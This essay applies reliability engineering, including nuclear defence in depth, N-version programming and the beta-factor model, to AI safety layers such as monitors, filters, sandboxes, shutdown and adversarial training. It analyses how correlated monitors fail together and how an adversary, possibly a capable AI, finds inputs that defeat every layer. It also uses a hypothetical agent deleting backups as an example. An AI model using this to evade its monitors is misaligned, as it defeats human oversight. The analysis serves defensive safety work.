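# Defence in depth for AI safety: combining fault prevention with fault tolerance

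## What do fault prevention, fault tolerance and defence in depth mean?

Defence in depth means protecting a dangerous system with several layers of safety measures, so that no single failure leads to an accident. Some layers keep faults from arising, which engineers call fault prevention. Others keep the whole system safe even when part of it is faulty, which they call fault tolerance. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1960s, and designers of aircraft and computers have their own versions. The idea is newer in AI, where training is the main preventive measure. Developers now also surround their models with monitors, filters and access limits, which they often describe as layers.

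### From fault to error to failure

Computer scientists who study reliability distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which mean much the same in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or whatever investigators judge the cause to be.

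A fault can lie dormant in a system for years, producing an error only when some input or condition activates it. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites a wrong value before using it. If an error reaches the system's interface with its users, the system fails, and that failure is a fault for any larger system that depends on it. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the three steps in this chain activation, propagation and causation.

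Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its file storage. Some of the people who labelled the agent's training data wrongly marked deleting backups as acceptable, and training left a corresponding defect in the model's weights. This defect is the fault, and it stays dormant for months because nobody asks the agent about backups. Then a request mentions "old archives", and the model computes a plan that includes deleting the backup folder. The plan is an error. If the agent issues the delete command, the model has failed. For the storage system, however, the command is an incoming fault, and whether the company loses data depends on whether the storage software requires a second confirmation.

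The same event can be a failure or a fault, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. Much of the confusion about which AI measures "prevent" faults and which "tolerate" them comes from people drawing that boundary in different places.

Avizienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification is wrong. This matters for AI because developers rarely have a complete written account of the behaviour they want.

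### The four means, and what tolerance involves

The same paper describes four ways of making a system dependable. The first two provide dependable service: fault prevention keeps faults from occurring or entering the system, and fault tolerance keeps the system from failing when faults are present. The other two give grounds for confidence in that service. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults through testing, diagnosis and correction. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how many will appear later and what their likely effects are.

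Avizienis and colleagues recommend using all four because people do all of this work imperfectly. Good construction rules still let faults through. Testing misses some of these, and repairs add new ones. Tolerance mechanisms can catch part of what is left, but engineers build those mechanisms by the same imperfect methods, so the mechanisms need testing and protection too.

Fault tolerance begins with detection, because a system can rarely respond to an error it hasn't detected. The system can then recover in several ways. In rollback, it returns to a state that it saved before the error. In rollforward, it moves to a new state that is free of the error. In compensation, it has enough redundancy to deliver the right result despite the error, as when two computers outvote a faulty third. Voting can hide the gradual loss of spare units until too few remain, so practical designs add detection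 even where voting alone would give the right result.

The remaining part is containment, which means keeping an error from spreading while someone or something deals with it. Avizienis and colleagues include it as the isolation of a faulty component and as "error confinement areas", parts of a system whose boundaries errors should not cross, but they do not list it as a separate step. It deserves separate mention for AI agents because a developer can limit what an agent can access without being able to detect a bad action.

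### Five levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers turned the general advice into a scheme of levels. The concept entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). At first it had three levels, covering cautious design, control of abnormal operation, and safety systems for the accidents that designers had postulated. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 showed that plants could enter states well beyond those the designers had planned for, and the scheme grew to cover them. The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It sets out five levels, and the last column of the table adds the terms of prevention and tolerance.

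| Level | Objective | Main means | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation | Prevention |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and limiting systems, surveillance | Mostly tolerance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Tolerance |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond those plans | Accident management | Tolerance |
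| 5 | Reduce harm from a large radioactive release | Off-site emergency response | Tolerance by the surrounding society |

At Level 1, the builders of the reactor's cooling-water pipe choose a suitable steel, qualify the welding process and leave a margin between the working pressure and the pressure that would burst the pipe. Maintenance crews replace ageing parts, since corrosion can cause a sudden rupture. At Level 2, inspectors look for cracks without damaging the pipe, and automatic systems keep coolant pressure, temperature and water level within limits and alert the control room to faults. Strictly, finding and mending a crack is fault removal, which is why the table has "mostly".

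If the pipe still breaks, the plant is at Level 3, which covers accidents that designers postulate in advance. The reactor protection system starts the safety systems, which must keep the fuel cool and confine radioactive material inside the containment building. If every train of a safety system fails, the plant has reached Level 4. Operators then improvise within a prepared framework. They may feed the steam generators from any source of fresh water, or release pressure from the containment through filters so that it does not break. Level 5 applies if a good deal of radioactive material escapes anyway. The authorities then measure exposure, tell people to shelter or leave, and control food.

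By Level 5 the plant has failed, and "tolerance" applies only if the system is defined to include the surrounding region. Nuclear engineers also use "prevention" more broadly than computer scientists do. They mean preventing accidents, so they call a safety system preventive if it averts core damage after a pipe break, even though it tolerates the broken pipe.

The IAEA report puts prevention first because once a plant has left its normal state, its equipment generally works less well, and measures taken then are less effective and less predictable. The report also states that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing, and that accident management must not be used to excuse poor design at the earlier levels.

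The IAEA still uses the five levels in its 2024 guide to checking a plant's defences, *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*. Veneau and his co-authors argue that the Fukushima accident of 2011 confirmed the scheme's merits, though they work for the French operator EDF and so have a stake in the question.

### The Swiss cheese model

Outside the nuclear industry, most people know defence in depth from the Swiss cheese model. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard pass through them all.

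Holes have two sources in Reason's account. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, as when the Chernobyl operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses built in by designers, managers and writers of procedures, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. Like dormant faults, they may have no effect for years, but an organisation can look for them before anything goes wrong. Reason, a psychologist, concluded as the engineers did that an organisation should limit dangerous errors and, because this never wholly works, also build systems that tolerate errors and contain the damage.

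The Swiss cheese model resembles the nuclear scheme because a nuclear engineer helped create it. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the model to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the engineer, John Wreathall, drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later compared the model to Swiss cheese.

Above all, the picture leaves out whatever connects the slices. It shows them separately, as if the holes in each had their own causes. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objects that the model assumes independent barriers and ignores the underlying causes of events, apart from missing barriers. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to the straight arrow through the holes because it suggests a simple line of causes in a system that doesn't change. Larouzee and Le Coze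 reply that the critics have attacked only the simplified drawing of 2000. A version from 1993 had a separate path along which management decisions weaken the barriers directly, and Reason never meant the model as a theory that an experiment could refute.

This is a fair defence of Reason, but it is less help to a reader who has only the drawing, which omits even the distinction between active failures and latent conditions. A single decision to cut the maintenance budget can open holes in several slices at once, and the drawing does not show that this can happen.

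In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well. Of these, 61% accepted that a slice could represent a defence that prevents an error, but only 16.5% accepted that it could represent a procedure that eases an error's consequences. To make the system safer, 89% said they would plug a hole and 32% would add a slice. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, many respondents seem to have interpreted the layers of defence mainly as prevention.

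### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform the same safety function. Two identical pumps in one room are redundant, but one fire can destroy both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure (the IAEA and Avizienis and colleagues write "common-mode"). The IAEA recommends physical separation and protective structures against hazards such as fire and flood. But separation does not protect against a mistake in the pumps' design or maintenance. For such mistakes, the IAEA recommends diversity, which means making the redundant parts different so that they do not share the defect.

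Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Designers use diverse components in the hope of achieving independence, but diversity does not guarantee it. Pumps from two manufacturers still stop together if they share a power supply. Similarly, the barriers around a nuclear site detect or delay an intruder, and all of them are useless without a response. Adding barriers provides redundancy, but according to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, such layers are not independent. Nor are an AI company's five monitors if they all send their alerts to one on-call engineer.

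Identical computers can protect against a burnt-out chip, because chips mostly burn out one at a time. They can also help with some software design faults. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault elusive if its activation depends on a rare combination of circumstances, and a program that rolls back and tries again may well avoid it. But the same input triggers a solid design fault every time, so every identical copy gives the same wrong answer, and only separately designed versions offer protection. By the same reasoning, two copies of one AI monitor share every defect in its weights.

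### Why engineers want both kinds of layer

Prevention reduces how often anything has to test the later layers. Suppose that a plant departs from normal operation ten times a year and that its later layers fail to stop one departure in a thousand. It will have an accident about once a century. If better maintenance cuts the departures to one a year, the interval grows to a thousand years, though nobody has touched the later layers. (This assumes that the remaining departures are no harder to stop than the ones maintenance removed, which is not guaranteed.)

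Fault tolerance can deal with faults that nobody foresaw, because detecting an error only requires recognising a wrong state, whatever caused it, while preventing a fault generally requires knowing something about its source. In nuclear plants, for example, traditional accident procedures start from a list of events, and operators must first work out which one has occurred. Symptom-based procedures, which were gaining support at the time of a 1996 IAEA report, start from the observed condition of the plant, so operators can act before they understand the cause.

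This advantage is limited because, as Avizienis and colleagues point out, every tolerance mechanism rests on assumptions about the faults it will meet. The mechanism may have defects of its own, or real faults may differ from those its designers assumed, for example by affecting several components at once. Avizienis and colleagues call a mechanism's effectiveness under these conditions its coverage, and describe poor coverage as a severe limit on what fault tolerance can achieve. A system can therefore tolerate unforeseen faults only if they cause errors that its detector can recognise.

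Layers also make safety easier to measure. If a single layer had to fail no more than once in a million demands, no one could observe it for long enough to confirm that rate. Three independent layers that each fail once in a hundred demands would reach the same figure, and engineers can observe a failure rate of one in a hundred. The IAEA makes this point in general terms, and adds that where levels are fewer or not fully independent, the requirements on each part become stricter and the data poorer. If the layers' failures are correlated, the combined failure rate can be far higher than one in a million.

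Fault tolerance cannot handle some faults. For example, the IAEA accepts that independent later levels of defence may not be feasible if a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly bursts. Designers therefore add precautions in the choice of materials, the margins and periodic inspection. Safety then depends entirely on prevention, and everyone involved ought to know that.

### Sorting the measures used for AI

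Researchers began applying these ideas to machine learning about a decade ago. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for machine-learning counterparts to four safety strategies from older branches of engineering. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) defines the same four. Inherently safe design excludes a hazard altogether, for example by avoiding hydrogen in an airship. Safety reserves are margins. A system with "safe fail" remains safe when it fails at its intended task, and procedural safeguards govern how people use the system. Inherently safe design is close to fault prevention, and safe fail is close to fault tolerance. Varshney proposed interpretable models for the former and handing difficult or rare cases to a human for the latter. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) set out a research agenda that included monitoring alongside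 robustness and alignment, and so covered both fault prevention and fault tolerance.

We can sort current AI safety measures using the definitions of Avizienis and colleagues. We treat the trained model as the part that may be faulty, and the product around it as the system to keep safe.

| Measure | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Takes harmful or wrong material out of the training data | Prevention |
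| Safety training | Adjusts the model so that fewer inputs lead to harmful behaviour | Prevention |
| Monitor | Flags harmful outputs or actions while the model runs | Tolerance (detection) |
| Output filter | Blocks a harmful answer before it reaches the user | Tolerance (detection, containment) |
| Sandbox | Runs the model's actions in an isolated environment | Tolerance (containment) |
| Restricted permissions | Limit the files, tools and accounts that an agent can reach | Tolerance (containment) |
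| Rollback | Undoes an agent's changes or restores an earlier model | Tolerance (recovery) |
| Shutdown | Stops the system | Tolerance (containment, recovery) |

Shutdown counts as recovery only if stopping leaves the system in a safe state. A chatbot can simply stop, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in worse order than if it had finished. Designers then need a fallback that can carry on, such as the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one.

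Several measures count as both fault prevention and fault tolerance. An input filter that rejects a dangerous request is preventive because it keeps a dormant fault in the model from being triggered. But the fault remains, so the product is safe only in the sense that it tolerates a faulty part. Restricted permissions also serve both purposes. An agent that never had the password to the payment system cannot misuse it, so the developer has excluded that hazard. The restriction also contains errors that arise for other reasons.

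Training can also provide fault tolerance. A developer may train a model to check its own work and correct its mistakes, which puts detection and recovery inside the model. This self-correction has a weakness as a layer of defence, because the check depends on the same weights as the work being checked. Training a model to refuse malicious requests prevents a fault in the model, but it also helps the product as a whole tolerate external faults, in this case hostile users. Conversely, a monitor becomes part of prevention once developers use its verdicts as a training signal, and it is unclear whether it can still serve as a separate check afterwards.

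Tests that developers run before release, including attempts by hired experts to provoke bad behaviour, find faults for developers to remove or help estimate how many remain. They are neither fault prevention nor fault tolerance. A test that finds a dangerous behaviour protects nobody until the developer retrains the model, adds a layer of defence or decides not to release it.

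## How much safety does an extra layer add?

An extra layer adds safety only if it stops some of what the earlier layers let through. Its average failure rate is a poor guide to this, because whatever gets past one layer is rarely a typical sample. Engineers call each occasion on which a protection has to act a demand, whether it is a burst pipe in a reactor or a harmful request to a chatbot. For any two layers A and B:

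P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails on a demand that has defeated A)

If layers A and B fail independently, B is no more likely to fail on the demands where A fails than on any others, so the rate at which both fail is the product of their individual failure rates. Two layers that each fail on 1% of demands then fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, and each further independent layer with the same failure rate divides that figure by another hundred. If B tends to fail where A fails, it adds less safety, and it can add almost none.

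### Shared causes and the beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have long used a simple correction for hardware, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable every layer at once, such as the loss of a common power supply, while the rest arise separately in each layer. If each layer fails with probability p, then for two layers:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

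Here βp is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that both layers fail separately on the same demand. If p is 1% and β is 10%, the shared term is 0.001 and the squared term is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. The total is about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times the independent estimate.

| Number of layers | No shared failures | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
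| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The third layer barely helps because it only reduces the separate failures, which were already a small part of the total. No number of such layers can bring the figure below βp, here 1 in 1,000. Halving β, perhaps by giving each layer its own power supply, would lower the figure for two layers to about 1 in 1,700, which is better than any number of layers with β at 10%. With β still at 10%, adding a third layer that shares nothing with the other two would lower it to about 1 in 92,500.

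Engineers estimate β from the failure records of similar equipment or, if there are none, from checklists covering factors such as separation and maintenance. The model suits identifiable causes better than design mistakes, which may make two layers fail together on some demands but not on others.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s, was meant to avoid shared causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Software engineers hoped that teams who never talked to one another would share mistakes only by chance.

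Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call θ the difficulty of the input. Now pick two programs at random. On any particular input they really do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the figure that matters is the average of θ² over all inputs:

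P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the result if failures are assumed to be independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true of a real problem. So separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the separation was perfect. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program has failed too.

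When programs share the same hard inputs, they can fail together far more often than independence would predict. Suppose that each program fails half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so a single program fails on 0.5% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 0.005 squared, or 1 in 40,000. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 1 input in 400, a hundred times as many. Adding a third program only halves the joint failure rate, because the first two fail together only on hard inputs, where the third also fails half the time.

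Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficult each input was, so they tried distributions they considered plausible. In one, programs failed on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and only a tenth of the programs failed on even the hardest inputs. A majority vote needed seventeen versions to be wrong on fewer than one in a billion inputs, where the independence formula called for five. They also found cases in which adding versions made the vote less reliable. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a single program has a 60% chance of being wrong, a vote among three has a 65% chance, and a vote among a very large number is almost certain to be wrong. This problem is specific to voting, whereas most safety layers are arranged so that any one of them can stop the accident.

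The result describes the average pair of programs. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs and so be more reliable than the independent estimate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers also cannot easily use the formula to predict the reliability of a new system, because measuring θ would mean writing many programs for the same task.

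### The 27-program experiment

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students write programs for the same task, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

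Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared the 241 results from each program with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07% and six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. A common teacher or campus does not explain this, because programs from different campuses also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and an Irvine program that failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000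 tests overall failed on all 323.

About half of all the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and some of these shared mistakes were simple. The program had to judge whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them and checking whether it was 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Programmers could make the same mistake without copying each other, and Knight and Leveson doubted that there was any clear way to prevent this.

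The experiment refuted the hypothesis that these programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson claimed no more than that. Extra versions still helped on average. They later reported that groups of three programs, taking a majority vote, failed on an average of 0.004% of tests, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some of the groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

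The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis, first author of the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures described earlier, and the dispute lasted for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis as dismissing their "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and his former students argued that a more disciplined method, with stricter testing and rules for communication, would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six flight-control programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

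Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the voter compares only the outputs. As far as they could find, the flight-control study had never tested for independence. They also thought its 64-page specification had dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Like Knight and Leveson, their critics had used students as programmers.

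Knight and Leveson seem to have been right on the narrow question of whether programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs. According to Knight and Leveson, the project's analysis also rejected independence. One of their critics, John Kelly, took part in the project. Groups of three again did much better than single programs, with failure rates of 0.02% against 0.6%. The size of the effect in big industrial systems remained unknown because the university programs were all small. The critics were right that programming practice might change it, but someone would have to test that.

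### Making layers different on purpose

Keeping teams apart leaves diversity to chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, because an input that trips up most programs written one way may be easy for those written another way. The formula becomes:

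P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two layers fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, the programs fail half the time on 1% of inputs. If that 1% is completely different for methods A and B, no input can make both fail, and the joint failure rate is zero. If a tenth of the hard inputs are the same, the joint failure rate is 1 in 4,000, which is ten times worse than the independent estimate and ten times better than using one method twice.

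In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini go a step further and suggest tailoring each layer to the threats most likely to get through the others. They discuss programs that detect intruders on a computer network. Suppose that attacks come in two types, equally common, and that three detectors miss them at these (invented) rates:

| Detector | Misses of type 1 | Misses of type 2 | Average |
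|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| B | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| C | 18% | 2% | 10% |

Detectors A and C together miss 0.28% of attacks, while A and B together miss 0.48%, assuming that failures are independent within each type of attack. A and C do better because C is good at catching the types that A often misses. A buyer who chose two detectors by their average failure rates would pick A and B instead, so Littlewood and Strigini want testers to report results for each type of attack.

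Deliberately making software versions different also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software for the A320's flight controls. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. The cost of writing several versions used to be another obstacle, but language models have made code much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. We need to measure whether versions written by the same model, or by similar ones, differ where it matters, as we do for AI safety measures generally.

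Engineers who cannot assume that layers fail independently have to test them together, which makes measurement harder because joint failures are rare. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, they need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues. For 1 in 10,000, they need 46,000. Engineers completed a test of that size for the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the far stricter levels that aviation requires. Several modest layers are easier to measure than one excellent layer if each can be tested separately, but they lose much of that advantage when they have to be tested together.

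### When another layer does harm

All these calculations assume that a new layer leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The sociologist Charles Perrow disputed this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in systems where parts interact in ways nobody planned and trouble spreads faster than operators can understand it, a safety device is another part that can fail and cause unexpected interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

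Perrow's critics point to organisations that run complicated and dangerous systems with few accidents. Todd La Porte and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that redundancy was one reason for their good record. The Fermi accident is also a stronger argument against some layers than others. A plate in the coolant stream can obstruct the flow, while a monitor that only reads an AI agent's actions has fewer ways to interfere with them. A monitor that can also block actions or halt the agent partway through a task has more. Perrow gave designers good reason to look for such interactions, but no way to calculate when the risk they add outweighs the protection a layer provides.

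The political scientist Scott Sagan added two objections about how people respond to extra layers, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on guarding nuclear sites. The first is that responsibility becomes diffuse. A guard who knows that three others are on duty may watch less carefully, and a reviewer may approve an AI system's doubtful output, assuming that a later filter will catch anything serious. The second is that people respond to the extra safety by taking more risks. In the beta-factor example, a second layer cuts accidents to about a ninth. If managers then allow ten times as many dangerous operations, there will be slightly more accidents than before.

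Managers can address both by making a named person answerable for each layer, testing every layer with the others switched off, and treating a demand that reaches the last layer as a failure of the earlier ones, even if nothing bad happened. The IAEA's rule against running a plant with a layer missing has the same purpose. Risk-taking isn't always a mistake, since people often build a safeguard so that they can do something useful that was too dangerous without it. The harm comes when they overestimate how much protection the safeguard adds, which they will do if they multiply the failure rates of correlated layers.

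False alarms are a more predictable drawback. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an AI agent's actions is harmful and that a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million actions then include 100 harmful ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms. If there are five such monitors, any one of them can flag an action, and their mistakes are independent, then about 49,000 harmless actions are flagged, or nearly 500 for each harmful one. A reviewer who has to read all of these will probably start to skim.

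Requiring two monitors to agree before acting reduces false alarms but increases misses. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, acting on either alarm misses 1% of harmful actions and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless ones. Acting only when both agree cuts false alarms to 0.01% but misses 19% of harmful actions. It is often better to limit the harm a false alarm does. Knight and Leveson describe how Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. A needless red light only delays a train, but not every system has such a harmless response available.

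A new layer also takes money and attention from the existing ones. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) suggests that faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better investment early in the Covid pandemic than the many layers of masks, distancing and tracing. Chris Leong comments on the essay that several layers far too weak for the threat are not defence in depth. Another commenter objects that safety engineers never meant layers to excuse weak barriers. OscarD replies that budgets are limited, so someone has to choose which measures to fund.

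The usual argument for a second layer is that improving a single layer brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing one of these faults hardly changes the failure rate, so once mostly such faults remain, a second layer may be a better use of the money. But whether a system has reached that point depends on the system and its stage of development. Knight and Leveson complained that only one of the university experiments on N-version programming had compared it with other ways of spending the money.

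### An adversary looks for the way through

So far the demands have come from nature or from ordinary use. When an intelligent adversary chooses them, the average of θ matters much less than its highest values, because the adversary will look for inputs that defeat every layer and use those, however rare they are in normal traffic.

In the earlier example, two programs that each fail half the time on the same 1% of inputs fail together on 1 ordinary input in 400. An attacker who knows which inputs are hard can use only those, and will succeed with one attempt in four. Trying ten different hard inputs gives a 94% chance of at least one success. Adding a third program of the same kind lowers that to 74%, but the attacker can make up the difference by trying about twenty inputs. Authorised testers have also defeated layered safeguards on AI systems.

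Littlewood and Strigini think it is too general to say, as people in computer security often do, that whoever can beat one defence can beat two copies of it. The same set of layers can be strong against one threat and useless or worse against another. Their example is the thirteen root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet, where one working server is enough to provide the service. Physically destroying all thirteen takes thirteen times the work of destroying one. Guessing their passwords also takes thirteen times the work, if each server has its own well-chosen password. But if all the servers run software with the same defect, the extra twelve add almost no work for an attacker. And if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the rest, each additional server gives an attacker another way in.

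They also argue that probability still applies when attacks are deliberate, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the defender is uncertain about the attacker. But the defender cannot estimate these probabilities from a record of ordinary use. A detector's performance last year may be a poor guide to its performance next year, once attackers have learned what it misses.

Layers can still help against an adversary by slowing attempts down and making them visible. OscarD gives the example of outposts that cannot stop an invading army but can delay it and report its position. Similarly, a filter that stops only some attacks can alert the defender to the others. If the defender shuts the attacker out after three failed attempts, the chance of success in the two-program example drops from 94% to 58%. This works only if someone acts on the alerts and the attacker cannot return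 under another name or practise on a copy of the system.

OscarD expects the adversary in the most serious AI scenarios to be a hostile state or an AI system more capable than its overseers, and doubts that many weak defences would stop either. He would much rather have one strong, simple argument that a superintelligent AI is safe, with steps that people can all check, than several vague ones. He concedes that such arguments are hard to find and that even a very good one may contain an unnoticed flaw.

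## How far can training prevent an AI system from failing?

Training can greatly reduce the number of inputs on which a model fails, but no one has yet shown that a capable model can withstand attackers who keep searching for the rest. Ordinary training improves a model's average performance, but attackers look for the inputs on which it performs worst. Developers have tried to improve worst-case performance by training models on attacks, proving that small changes to an input cannot change the output, teaching models to refuse harmful requests, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

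### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, an algorithm looks for a model f with the lowest average loss:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over the training data. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

min over f of E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

T is a set of changes that an attacker might make without changing the right answer, such as slightly altering each pixel of a photograph. The inner step finds the change that most increases the model's error, and the outer step adjusts the model so that even this change causes little error. Developers can only approximate the inner step, because they cannot try every change in T.

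Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, applied this to language models that sort text, for instance into spam and ordinary email. One round of their loop went as follows:

1. Run an automated attack against the current model on a random selection of training examples, and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from that pool and from the clean training data.
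3. Train the model on them, with the right answers attached, and save a copy for testing.

The next round attacks the updated model, so the new examples target its remaining weaknesses. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size.

Choosing T is difficult. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer has to know in advance what attackers may do, and nobody can list all the ways of rewording a request. Developers therefore train against known attacks until someone finds a new one. Howe and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they moved the attack text to a different part of the message. The larger models kept most of their protection after a slight move, but no model reliably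 did after a bigger one.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A model that resists every attack used in training may still fail against a better one, so some researchers have looked for defences that come with a proof. The best-known for image classifiers is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the standard guarantee in 2019. It makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, has the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label.

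If an attacker alters the original picture slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly. The new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the copies, more than half, receive the winning label. Then no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values. If σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p is 99%, then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. On a picture 224 pixels square, an attacker could make a change nearly as large as R by turning one colour value of one pixel from darkest to brightest. A change of size R spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values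 would alter each by less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

The guarantee is strong but covers only a small region around each picture. It applies to the vote, not to a single run of the classifier, and because p is estimated from a finite sample, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty. A certified answer can also be wrong, as when a program mistakes a cat for a dog and does so consistently throughout the region. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures on which the answer is both right and stable out to a given radius. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

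Attackers also do not have to stay inside the certified radius. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists rotating images and adding patches to them among the attacks that such certificates do not cover. The idea of a small change is even less useful for language, because a paraphrase can replace every word of a request without changing its meaning.

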